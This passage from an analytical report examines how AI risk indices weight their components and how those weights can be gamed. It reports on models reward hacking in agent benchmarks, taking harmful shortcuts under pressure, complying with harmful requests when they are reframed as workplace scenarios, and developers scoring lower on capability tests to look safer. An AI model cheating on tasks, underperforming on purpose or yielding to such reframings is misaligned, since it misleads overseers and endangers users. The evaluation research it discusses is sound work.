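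The score in one of KYA's worked examples is hard to reproduce. A bank's loan-review agent scores 77, in the High band. The listed points are 30 for working without oversight, 20 for financial data, 12 for an administrator's tool and 6 for write access, with a multiplier of 1.25. These give 85, which is already in the Critical band, and including the 5 starting points raises the score to 91. KYA also gives credits for things like completed audits, so an unlisted credit may explain the gap.

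KYA lets customers make its default weights stricter but never looser, which is a useful protection against customers who adjust the weights to suit themselves. This works because KYA adds up points, so raising one weight leaves the others unchanged. In a weighted average, the weights must sum to 1, so a company could raise the weight on its best dimension, call this stricter, and thereby lower the weight on its worst.

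### A separate layer for the evidence in AITBM

None of these formulas would have caught the bank's misleading test log, since they take their inputs as given. AITBM, a framework for rating AI systems, tries to allow for weak evidence by scoring confidence separately. Its final score runs from 0 to 10, with 10 the riskiest:

score = min(10, 10 × O × [0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − V)] ÷ A)

O is the risk of the deployment, V is the strength of the system itself on 21 checks, and A is confidence in the evidence. A is the cube root of provenance × evaluation coverage × freshness, each between 0 and 1. Coverage is the product of three numbers, one of which is set by who did the testing, at 1.00 for an outside assessor, 0.80 for an internal team and 0.60 for a self-assessment. Freshness decays with time, with a half-life of about 30 days for the riskiest systems.

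If everything else about the evidence is perfect, self-assessment raises the risk score by only 19%, because A is the cube root of 0.60, or 0.84. Without the cube root, the penalty would be 67%. If O is 0.5 and an outside assessor would find a V of 0.73, the score would be 1.9. A company that assesses itself gets the same score by claiming a V of 0.80, so it benefits from self-assessment if it claims any more than that.

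The formula also has sharp steps. AITBM multiplies the deployment risk by 1.60 if all four of its components are above 0.75, but by 1.35 if only three are. A company with all four at 0.76 could cut its score by about 16% by arguing one of them down to 0.75.

AITBM's formula uses 0.15 to represent risk that no safeguard can remove. The paper describes this value as calibrated, meaning that it was chosen to reproduce the known result of one case, Finbot. A formula with one adjustable number can usually fit one case, so the match is little evidence of how well the formula would fit a second. AITBM lists sensitivity validation as future work. It also gives a shorter version of the formula in which a perfectly secure system still scores 1.5, whereas the full version gives 0.75 when O is 0.5 and the evidence is perfect.

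### Equal weights, expert opinion and statistics

An index builder can defend weights by making them equal, asking experts, deriving them statistically, fitting them to observed losses, or declaring them a political choice.

The best argument for equal weights is that nobody can tune them. When there is little evidence about which risk matters more, a builder who chooses unequal weights claims knowledge they don't have. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) roughly follows the equal-weight approach with 64 observable factors, such as data sensitivity or the frequency of security incidents. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each factor that applies, up to 5. Assessors can adjust for factors that apply only in part, and Murphy and Matthews say the method still needs empirical validation.

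Equal weights don't remove the builder's discretion, because the builder still decides how to divide risk into dimensions. With three equally weighted dimensions, privacy counts for a third of the total. If the builder splits privacy into leaks of training data and leaks of customer records, privacy counts for half. Murphy and Matthews argue that small overlaps between factors hardly matter in additive scoring. But on their scale, counting one factor twice can move an impact rating from 3 to 4, and because they multiply impact by likelihood, the risk score rises by a third.

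Their complete formula has a larger weakness:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

A company that rates its own controls at 5 gets a risk score of zero, regardless of the other two ratings. AITBM's 0.15 prevents this, though the value may be arbitrary.

Expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for the weights, is the only one of the five methods that can draw on technical knowledge about harms that haven't happened yet, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Incident counts are a poor measure of these risks. For example, CORTEX gives a likelihood of 1 out of 5 to systems that learn to pursue the wrong goal, based on 12 incidents.

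Outsiders can't check an expert's weight against anything, and the result depends on who is on the panel. If five experts propose 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber misuse, the average is 0.5, but leaving out the expert who proposed 0.3 raises it to 0.55. Experts can also usually defend an order better than a number. AITBM weights five signs that a system has changed since its assessment at 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, on the grounds that changes in behaviour are the strongest sign and gaps in monitoring the weakest. Weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 would fit that argument equally well.

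Weights in a linear index act as exchange rates, so a panel should probably answer questions about trade-offs, such as "How many leaked customer records are as bad as one successful request for hacking help?" This is harder to answer than "How important is privacy?", but it gives the formula the number it needs. The builder should also publish each expert's answers, because their spread gives a reasonable range for testing the index later.

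Statistical methods derive the weights from the data instead. Entropy weighting, which Muhammad and colleagues mention as an option for CORTEX, gives more weight to indicators on which systems differ more. Other methods base the weights on which indicators rise and fall together. Anyone who applies the same method to the same data gets the same weights, so the calculation is easy to audit and harder to skew towards a preferred system.

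Entropy weighting can overlook serious harms because it weights each indicator by how much it varies across systems. If every chatbot in the comparison group leaks 40 customer records, privacy gets no weight. The weights would also change whenever a new system joined the group. Developers also produce the data, so a developer with many models could influence the weights through the models it submits.

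### Weights from insurance claims

Fitting weights to losses has an obvious appeal, because the weights then depend on what failures cost. An insurer also has a reason to get them right, since it loses money if it underestimates a risk and loses customers if it overestimates one. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, work out how this could be done for AI agents. They start with a log of everything the agent did and give each action a score:

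action score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of four other features)

The other features are how far the damage could spread, how uncertain the action is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. Because irreversibility multiplies the rest, an action that only reads data scores zero. The scores for a whole task feed into an estimate of the probability p of a claim, which gives the expected payout:

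expected payout = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible that the customer pays first, C is the most the insurer will pay, ρ is the share that the customer keeps, and v is a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent. The premium adds an allowance for costs and a charge for very bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected payout + λ × average payout in the worst 5% of cases

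In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, prices that used the full log and the customer's circumstances were off by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a flat price per product. This is weak evidence for the framework, because its own rules also generated the losses, and a price built from the same inputs should fit them well. The simulation does illustrate how much the same model's risk depends on the customer. With a flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. A single set of weights for every deployment would likewise overstate the risk for some customers and understate it for others.

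The result was weaker on real data. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the action scores, after a simple calibration, ranked a failed run above a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of actions reached 68%. Xu and colleagues still prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can see why it is high, and an auditor would probably accept the lower accuracy for the same reason.

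Histories of settled claims for AI agents don't exist yet, so Xu and colleagues set the size of losses from 31 public cases. They built the score for each action by hand and fitted only the two numbers that turn the combined score into a probability. Human experts accepted 295 of 300 economic labels unchanged, which supports the labelling rules but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading their results as a comparison of policies, not as final insurance rates.

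Even good claims data would understate or omit some harms. With a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $1 million, a loss of $1.01 million and a loss of $100 million lead to the same payout, so weights fitted to claims would treat them as equally bad. The attribution discount also understates harms that are hard to trace, such as manipulation that gradually changes users' beliefs. Harm to people with no claim under the policy doesn't appear in the data.

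Insurers also can't derive every number from claims. The charge for very bad outcomes, λ, depends on how much the insurer wants to protect itself. In the simulations, charging for the worst outcomes raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8% when λ was 1, but only from 1.7% to 23.8% when λ was 0.3. A higher λ also drove customers away. The number of past cases needed to learn reliable prices grows with the number of features in the log. Xu and colleagues conclude that their method suits agents with a narrow role and fixed permissions, and they exclude agents that create new goals for themselves, which may pose the most serious risks.

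### Weights as an openly political choice

The number of data leaks that would be as bad as one successful cyberattack depends partly on whose losses count and how much. An elected body or a regulator can settle this openly, give its reasons, and face complaints from people who disagree, which is more honest than calling the answer technical. Even Murphy and Matthews, whose framework responds to American policy documents that ask for objective AI, say that eliminating subjective judgement is neither possible nor desirable.

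The danger of choosing weights politically is lobbying. Developers know which weights would help them and can afford to argue for them, while the people at risk may not know that a consultation is taking place. A political choice can also ignore evidence, and a new government can reverse it. If the weights change every few years, nobody can tell from the scores whether systems have become safer.

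Two studies from the European Commission's JRC deal with the choices a regulator would face. As studies, they place no duties on developers.

One proposed system aggregates benchmark scores to sort general-purpose AI models into categories. Any such sum needs weights, and if a law attached duties to a category, the weights could determine which developers have those duties. Suppose a model scores 90 on coding and 50 on science, and the threshold for a stricter category is 70. With equal weights, it scores 70 and falls under the stricter rules. With 45% of the weight on coding and 55% on science, it scores 68 and avoids them. The developer would then want its model to look less capable, which reverses the usual incentive to score high on benchmarks.

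The other study pairs a capability trigger with safety benchmarks. In such a design, the capability result determines whether a model needs closer attention, and the safety benchmarks then provide evidence about how it behaves. Because the two are separate, nobody has to decide how many points of good behaviour offset a point of dangerous capability. Someone still has to set the trigger level, and that choice is also political if legal duties follow from it.

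### How much the result depends on the weights

None of these justifications produces one correct set of weights, so a builder should run a sensitivity analysis to find out how much the choice matters. The builder varies the weights over a defensible range and reports how often the ranks or grades change.

The bank's chatbot scored 80 on cyber misuse, 60 on manipulation and 20 on privacy, for a total of 62 and a C. Suppose a rival scores 60 on all three. Its total is 60 whatever the weights are, so it ranks second. Now let the weight on cyber misuse vary evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and the weight on privacy between 0.1 and 0.3, with manipulation taking the rest. The chatbot's total is

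60 + 20 × (weight on cyber misuse) − 40 × (weight on privacy)

and it ranges from 56 to 68. The rival comes first whenever the weight on privacy is more than half the weight on cyber misuse, which happens in 25% of cases. The order of the two is therefore fragile. The grade is not, because a B needs 70 and both systems get a C every time. A bank that buys nothing below a B can ignore the argument about weights.

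The result depends on how far the weights are allowed to move. If each of the two weights can move by only 0.05 in either direction, the rival wins in about 6% of cases, and at 0.02 it never wins. A builder who wants an index to look robust can choose a narrow range, so the range needs a reason as well, such as the spread of answers from an expert panel.

CORTEX includes simulations, but they vary the inputs and keep the weights fixed. For its chat assistant, replacing the default weights with six equal ones gives these results:

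| Vulnerability groups | Default weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 0.770, High | 0.717, High |
| Prompt injection and five others | 0.756, High | 0.710, High |
| Surveillance misuse | 0.730, High | 0.697, borderline |
| False outputs and five others | 0.705, High | 0.686, Moderate |
| Thirteen other groups | 0.512 to 0.682, Moderate | 0.594 to 0.675, Moderate |
| Two groups with no likelihood | 0.438, Low | 0.558, Moderate |

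With the changed weights, eight of the 29 groups change tier, and surveillance misuse falls in the small gap between the published bands. The ranking stays the same only because every group has the same values for the five other components, so severity alone determines the order. The score for discriminatory outcomes moves by 0.053, nearly five times the standard deviation that CORTEX reports from its simulations. The simulations therefore understate the uncertainty in the scores.

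Xu and colleagues went further by repeating their comparison of policies under 500 random changes to the labels and to the program that reads the logs. They call this a sensitivity analysis, not a guarantee. Weights aren't always the main source of doubt. In finance, for example, they explain only a small part of the disagreement between rating agencies.

### Fixing and publishing weights in advance

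A builder who already knows the results can choose weights to get a particular grade. For the bank's chatbot, weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 give exactly 70, a B. The builder could give a plausible reason for each weight, for example that cyberattacks do the most damage. Someone who had to fix the weights before seeing the scores could still favour cyber misuse, but wouldn't know that a privacy weight of 0.05 was low enough for a B and 0.1 was not.

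Publishing the weights in advance also lets auditors compare them with the weights in the final calculation and ask for a reason if they differ. The same applies to the ends of each scale, the grade boundaries and the range for the sensitivity analysis, because changing any of these afterwards can have the same effect as changing a weight. When a new edition changes the weights, the builder can score the same results under both sets, so readers can tell how much of a system's improvement came from the new weights.

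Developers can also use published weights to decide where to spend, by comparing the gain from each dimension with its cost. KYA's weights are all in its public code, so anyone can see that an agent without human oversight gets 30 points and an agent with a human approving its actions gets none. Changing the setting and letting someone click "approve" all day is much cheaper than hiring people to check the agent's actions properly. KYA adds as many as 50 points for misbehaviour it observes while the agent runs, which may catch some of the damage, but it doesn't measure how carefully the human reads.

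One compromise is to give the weights to an auditor in a sealed file before testing starts and publish them with the results. The index's builder then can't adjust the weights to fit the scores, and developers can't aim for them in that round. Developers can aim for them in the next round unless the weights change, but changing them every round makes scores hard to compare across years. A developer can also object that it couldn't have known which risks to reduce first, and that objection is hard to dismiss when the grade decides contracts or legal duties. It is probably better to publish the weights and keep the test questions secret. A developer would then know, for example, that refusing hacking requests is worth half the total, but not which 200 requests the testers will use.

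## Tests of indices that score AI models

Secret test questions make an index harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. A group called EuroSafeAI released the Systemic Risk Index in September 2026 and kept almost nothing secret. Emmerson and colleagues, who built the index, published its code, data and results. It scores 18 models from nine developers on four dimensions, which match the systemic risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A higher score means a safer model.

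### From 1,188 test items to a grade

The items come from 19 public benchmarks, and each item goes through three stages. In the first, the model answers the item as published. This result doesn't count towards the score, because public questions may have been in the model's training data.

The second stage tests the model with four variations. One paraphrases the request, another switches it between formal and casual language, and a third reframes it, for example as "How would one do this?" The fourth is a follow-up asking whether the model is sure of its answer.

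The third stage puts the request into a simulated workplace. Another model, Hermes 4 70B, writes instructions for the assistant, supporting documents and a message from a fictional user. Emmerson and colleagues picked Hermes partly because it rarely refuses. In their published example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request for an AI that produces propaganda against feminist movements. When a fictional political consultant asked for the same thing with meeting notes attached, Maverick agreed and outlined a system.

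When a benchmark has a fixed answer or rule, a program marks the response. Otherwise two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, mark it independently against the benchmark's own criterion. The dashboard converts the scores to a 15-grade scale from F− to A+.

The weights are easy to work out from the published scores. Each dimension is a plain average of its benchmarks, and the total is a plain average of the four dimensions.

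| Dimension | Benchmarks that count | Share of the total for each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2 | 12.5% |
| Cyber offence | 3 | 8.3% |
| Loss of control | 1 | 25% |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 2.3% |

Emmerson and colleagues give no reason for these weights. One questionnaire about loss of control counts as much as all 11 manipulation benchmarks together.

### Average and worst case

Dashboard users can switch between two ways of combining the scores for the five versions of each item. The average view takes the mean of all five, while the worst-case view takes the lowest score for each item and averages those across items. Emmerson and colleagues report that scores are 14 to 37 points lower in the worst-case view, with Claude Sonnet 5 losing the least and Llama 3.1 8B the most.

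The switch can also reverse the order of two models:

| Model | Variations | Workplace scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.59 | 72.25 | 72.42 | 35.83 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.30 | 64.32 | 72.31 | 49.28 |

Llama's lead of 0.11 points in average score is too small to be meaningful. If every item were pass or fail and counted equally, each average would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Qwen's lead of more than 13 points in the worst case is much harder to attribute to chance.

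Llama's small lead also depends on another weight. The average gives the workplace scenario half the total and splits the other half equally among the four variations. If all five versions counted equally, Qwen would lead by 77.1 to 72.5, and there would be no reversal. The dashboard lets users switch between average and worst case, but the weighting within the average is easier to miss.

When a model's worst-case score is far below its average, its failures are spread over many items. A model that fails 10% of the time on each of an item's five versions, independently of the others, has an average of 90. But it passes all five versions on only 59% of items, so its worst-case score is 59. A model that always fails on the same 10% of items scores 90 on both measures. An attacker who tried all five versions of each request would succeed on 41% of items with the first model and 10% with the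 second. The worst-case score is therefore the better guide to determined misuse, but a bank whose customers ask once would probably learn more from the average.

The worst-case score also falls as testers try more versions, just as a lowest-score rule gets harsher with more dimensions. With ten versions instead of five, the first model would score 35 without any change in its behaviour, so scores can be compared over time only if the number of versions stays fixed.

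Changing the view affects the models' grades more than their ranks. None of the 18 models moves by more than two places in the ranking. A buyer who wants the safest of several models can therefore mostly ignore the change, but a buyer who requires a minimum score cannot ignore it.

The models' scores differ more in the workplace scenarios than on the original questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls from 72 on the original questions to 52 in the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 rises from 86 to 91. Seven of the 18 models do better in the scenarios, which may be because the invented memos make a malicious purpose more obvious or because some models recognise the scenario as a test.

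EuroSafeAI's other index, the Alignment Index in its *Research Output*, puts DeepSeek much closer to its competitors. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 70 points and a B, six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most models score above 90 on one of that index's measures, which raises their totals and leaves little room for differences. On the Systemic Risk Index, V4 Pro scores 60 on average and 31 in the worst case. The two indices measure different things, so both results could be correct, but a company could choose to quote only the more favorable one.

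### A slider that counts capability as risk

A model that is willing to help with an attack is more dangerous if it is also good at it. The dashboard therefore has a slider that brings in capability:

score(w) = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures general ability, and w is the weight that the user chooses. The formula is a weighted geometric mean of safety and lack of ability. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 the least able model ranks first, whatever its safety score.

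One invented model is safe and capable, with s = 88 and c = 58, and another is neither, with s = 45 and c = 20.

| Capability weight w | Safe, capable model | Unsafe, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 52.0 |
| 0.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| 0.75 | 50.5 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 80.0 |

The models' ranking reverses near w = 0.51. A user can't determine from the evidence whether 0.4 or 0.6 is the right weight, so two honest people can disagree about which model is safer given the same results. Emmerson and colleagues built the slider to show this dependence, and it does so better than a fixed weight would.

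The formula is still an odd way to express the idea behind it. If harm depends on how often a model misbehaves multiplied by its capability, the first model has a risk of 12 × 58 = 696 and the second 55 × 20 = 1,100. The safe model has the lower risk, and no one has to choose a weight. Under the slider's formula, even a model with a perfect safety score of 100 and a capability of 58 gets only 65 at w = 0.5, because it loses points for capability that it never misuses.

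A developer can therefore game the score, raising it by doing worse on the capability test. The score can also change without any change to the model. If Artificial Analysis rescaled its index and the first model's c fell from 58 to 50, the model's score at w = 0.5 would rise from 60.8 to 66.3. The slider is useful for exploring assumptions on a public dashboard, but a regulator or buyer who used it for decisions would have to fix w and justify that choice.

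### Which risks the benchmarks cover

Equal weights for the four dimensions are harder to accept because the evidence is weaker for some than for others. The whole loss-of-control score comes from one set of forced-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. These questions collect self-reports and don't test whether the model evades monitoring or resists a shutdown when it has the tools to do so, which is closer to what the dimension is supposed to cover.

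This also means that the easiest way for a developer to move up the ranking is probably to train on the questionnaire. xAI's models score 60.2 on loss of control and 59.6 in total. If xAI trained them to pick the modest answer every time, their loss-of-control score would rise to 100 and their total to about 69.5, above OpenAI's 67.5. A perfect result on DarkBench, one of the manipulation benchmarks, where xAI has 18.1, would add less than two points.

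Manipulation, by contrast, has plenty of benchmarks, but many of them are only loosely related to the risk. The dashboard describes this risk as shifting the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations, or of people making high-stakes decisions, without their noticing. In one benchmark, a model has to name role models from various countries and is marked down for listing figures from autocratic regimes. In others, it has to give approval ratings of political leaders or say whether it agrees with statements from a mid-century personality test. A model could express unpleasant political views without having any ability or tendency to manipulate people.

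Arguably only three of the 11 benchmarks directly test whether a model will try to influence people or help someone else do it. They cover requests for harmful political content, a role as a persuader with an unethical goal, and conversations meant to elicit flattery and similar tricks. If only these three counted, Anthropic's manipulation score would rise from 59.8 to 74.3, and the French developer Mistral's would fall from 26.7 to 14.7. The choice of benchmarks can therefore move a dimension's score by more than 10 points in either direction.

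A high score can also compensate for a low one within a dimension. The CBRN score averages results on HarmBench, which uses direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and SOSBench, where the requests are specific enough for the answers to be useful in practice. In the worst-case view, Google's models get 97.2 on HarmBench and 24.6 on SOSBench, for an average of 60.9, a B−. The B− alone doesn't show that the models refuse nearly all the direct requests but do badly on the more specific ones.

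Other indices that rely on existing benchmarks also have gaps in coverage, because the benchmarks do. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi and colleagues, 2025), which Emmerson and colleagues cite, mapped the questions in existing benchmarks to the same Code of Practice and found substantial gaps. Researchers have written many tests of what models refuse and of the opinions they express, partly because these are easy to run. To test loss of control, they have to build an environment where a model could actually escape supervision, and then decide what counts as an attempt.

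Giving a dimension with one benchmark the same weight as the others hides how little is known about it. The index's builder could show the number of benchmarks next to each score, or withhold the grade when there are too few. Loss of control and CBRN both have fewer than the European Commission's minimum of three indicators per dimension.

### Checking the index from its public files

An outsider can recompute much of the Systemic Risk Index. The dashboard's dimension scores match those calculated from the benchmark scores, to within rounding. But for all nine developers, the dashboard's worst-case total differs by about 0.3 to 1 point from the plain average of their models' scores in the results table. A different way of averaging can't fully explain this, because Alibaba has only one model in the index, Qwen 3.7 Flash, which scores 49.28 in the table, while Alibaba's total on the dashboard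 is 48.3. Anthropic's dashboard total of 73.5 is also higher than the scores of both its models, 73.09 and 73.22. The differences are small, and someone with the code could probably find the cause quickly.

The dashboard's results can also be traced fairly well. Readers can follow them down to individual benchmarks, each of which has a short description and a link to its source. But readers can't tell from the public files whether the marks are right or whether the altered questions still test the same thing.

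Both judges are models from developers whose models the index grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, which rank first and second. This doesn't show that the judges are biased. To test for bias, two people marked a sample of 95 responses without seeing the judges' marks. Emmerson and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dimension | Two people | People and GPT | People and Claude |
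|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 0.84 (15 responses) | 0.84 (15) | 1.00 (5) |
| Cyber offence | 0.78 (25) | 0.89 (25) | 0.84 (25) |
| Loss of control | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (4) |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.79 (50) | 0.66 (50) | 0.71 (49) |
| All | 0.82 (95) | 0.78 (95) | 0.79 (83) |

Overall, the judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. The perfect scores for loss of control come from only four or five responses, so they provide almost no evidence. Agreement is weakest on manipulation, which also has the most responses.

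The sample is also too small to detect favouritism. The 95 responses cover 18 models, or about five each, and a judge that marked its own developer's models slightly too high could still match human marks well overall. A better check would use several hundred responses and compare each judge's marks with human marks separately for its own developer's models. Replacing one judge with a model from a developer outside the index would take less work.

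Claude refused to mark 12 of the sampled responses, 10 of which were about weapons. A model seems more likely to refuse when a response contains real weapons advice, so the unmarked responses may be the worst ones. If so, Claude's agreement figure covers the easier cases.

A bigger worry is that the altered questions may no longer test the same harm. One person compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the harm. For manipulation, only half of the 16 sampled paraphrases and changes of register did. With so few items, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and even 75% would be poor. The check did not cover the reframed requests or the follow-up question.

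The published examples suggest how this happens. In one, the paraphrase asks for propaganda "based on gender", while the version with a changed register asks for "misogynistic information campaigns", which is more openly hostile and perhaps easier to refuse. In the workplace scenario, Hermes was told to leave out any rules of conduct but wrote instructions telling the assistant to work without ethical constraints, which makes the test harder than the original. In the worst-case view, one altered version like this can decide the whole item's score.

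A developer with a bad manipulation grade could fairly object to it on these grounds. Because the items are public, the developer could point out the faulty ones, and Emmerson and colleagues could fix them. An index with secret questions might contain the same errors without outsiders knowing. However, developers can also train on public items.

Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate their own understanding of it. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent, so carefully documenting a score's limits may not be enough to make readers aware of them. Twelve felt the dashboard made clear that one total is not enough to call a company safe. The volunteers were a convenience sample rating themselves, so actual understanding may well be lower.

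### Rewarding refusals without rewarding silence

The Systemic Risk Index does not penalize excessive refusals in its score, so a model that refuses every request looks perfectly safe. The dashboard separately shows results for legitimate security questions that a model ought to answer, and the order of developers is almost reversed on this benchmark. In the worst-case view, Mistral scores 98.8 and Anthropic 54.6. Because the benchmark is only diagnostic, a developer can improve its cyber grade by refusing more requests of every kind, without a penalty in its total score.

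Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The index uses four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks. One of the public evaluations adapts FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs that covers risks to national security and public safety and also checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

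The harmful and harmless requests involve the same kinds of harm, which makes crude gaming less attractive. If a developer trains its model to refuse anything that mentions explosives, the model refuses more of the harmful requests but answers fewer of the harmless ones. A model that can tell a bomb-maker's request from a chemistry student's does well on both measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model supports pairing measures in this way.

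How well the paired design works depends on the weights and the formula. With an arithmetic mean and two thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refuses everything would still score 67 out of 100, and a developer with a poor model might settle for that. A geometric mean would give the model that refuses everything a zero. The paired design also doesn't stop a developer from training on the four public evaluations, since a model could learn the right response to both halves of each pair.

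Artificial Analysis's index deliberately covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or the abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy because the correct response depends on judgement or context. This avoids the Systemic Risk Index's problem with political questionnaires, but a high score does not indicate whether a bank's chatbot will leak customer records.

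The index tests commercial models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, locally without safety filters, because a motivated attacker would do the same. A commercial model's score may therefore include the protection of its developer's filters, while an open model's score never includes any. The comparison is fair for assessing misuse by strangers, but it is misleading for procurement, since a bank that runs an open model behind a good filter would have a safer system than the score suggests.

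### A tracker without a total

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Its front page gives separate results for each benchmark instead of one total. The benchmarks measure how people could misuse a model, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves as an agent. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, the tracker gives a 5.7% chance that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds, 6.2% for biological weapons, and 8.0% for cheating on ordinary tasks.

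Without a total score, a good result on one measure can't offset a bad result on another, and there are no weights to defend. But a reader who needs one answer has to combine the results or let someone else choose which measure matters. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* made the cheating results its headline and presented the tracker as a list of the most honest models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) led with the gap between models and the poor results of open models.

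The 5.7% chance of success is for a single attempt. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, but the single-attempt figure still understates the danger from a persistent attacker.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them, which is the simplest way to game its tracker. The Systemic Risk Index can only reduce this kind of gaming by rewording its questions. Keeping the items private also means that outsiders can't trace a Gray Swan result to the items behind it or notice when an item is faulty. They have to trust either Gray Swan or an auditor who can see the items under a confidentiality agreement.

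| | Systemic Risk Index | Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Four systemic risks, through 17 benchmarks that count | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Misuse, safeguards and the behaviour of agents |
| Combined score | Yes, average or worst case | Yes, with more weight on refusals | Results shown separately |
| Test questions | Public, with variations | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Private |
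| Who built it | Mostly university researchers | A benchmarking company, with industry partners | A security company that sells to AI developers |

### Why two tests of cheating disagree

Gray Swan's cheating test and CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, both measure reward hacking, in which a model gets a good result on a task by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Comparing them is a rare chance to see whether separate measurements of one risk agree. The shortcuts CheatBench looks for include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

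| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| Gemini | 62.8% (3.8 Flash), 8.0% (4 Neon) | 75% |

Models that appear in both CheatBench and Gray Swan's test rank in a similar order, with Claude cheating far less than Grok, but their cheating rates differ. On CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 is the most honest model, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 comes second with a cheating rate of 39%. On Gray Swan's test, several models are below 10%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs. A buyer who refused any model that cheats more than 10% of the time would accept Claude Opus 5.5 based on one test and reject it based on the other.

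Some of the difference may come from model versions. IT Brew gives no version for Grok or Gemini, and Gray Swan's two Gemini figures show that models from one developer can differ widely. The version of Claude Opus 5.5 is the same in both, so the gap there likely comes from the tasks. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work. The average is higher when more of the scenarios offer an easy shortcut, such as an answer key the agent can find.

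Models that behave very differently can also have the same average. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 gets 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer could fix and a buyer could avoid, while the second is unpredictable. Publishing the results for each scenario would distinguish them without revealing the test items.

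Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that guardrails such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem. A test that forbids shortcuts would therefore give lower cheating rates than one that doesn't mention them. It isn't obvious which test is the better measure. Customers don't usually think to forbid cheating, but a company that deploys an agent can add that instruction for them.

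Small details of the set-up can change results by as much as the gap between these two tests. PropensityBench, described in *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025), gives an agent a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. When the researchers changed only the harmful tool's name, to an innocent one, OpenAI's o4-mini went from using it in 15.8% of cases to 59.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet went from 12.2% to 47.1%. The models had information about the consequences under both names.

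Pressure had a similar effect. Across models, the average rate of harmful choices rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it. An index builder can therefore get a reassuring or an alarming number from the same model by adjusting the test, and each version may be defensible. Builders who use such a rate in an index need to document the exact instructions, tool names and amount of pressure, and ideally the results for a few alternatives. The ranking of models seems more dependable than the percentages, so a fixed limit on cheating would be hard to justify with either test alone.

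### Who stands behind the scores

Designing a test involves so many choices that it matters who makes them. Artificial Analysis launched its index together with a taxonomy of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop, with support from two dozen other organisations. The index initially covers the harms that most concerned its industry partners. NVIDIA sells the chips that most AI developers use and makes its own open-weight models, Nemotron, so it has an interest in what the index measures.

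Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the taxonomy is part of a larger NVIDIA package, Model Risk Bench. The package contains risk definitions, evaluations and methods for further training, so a developer can find a weakness, train the model to correct it and measure the improvement. This is a sensible way to make models safer, but developers train and test with the same definitions, which makes it harder to tell a broad improvement from a narrow one. An evaluation that nobody trained against would help to distinguish the two.

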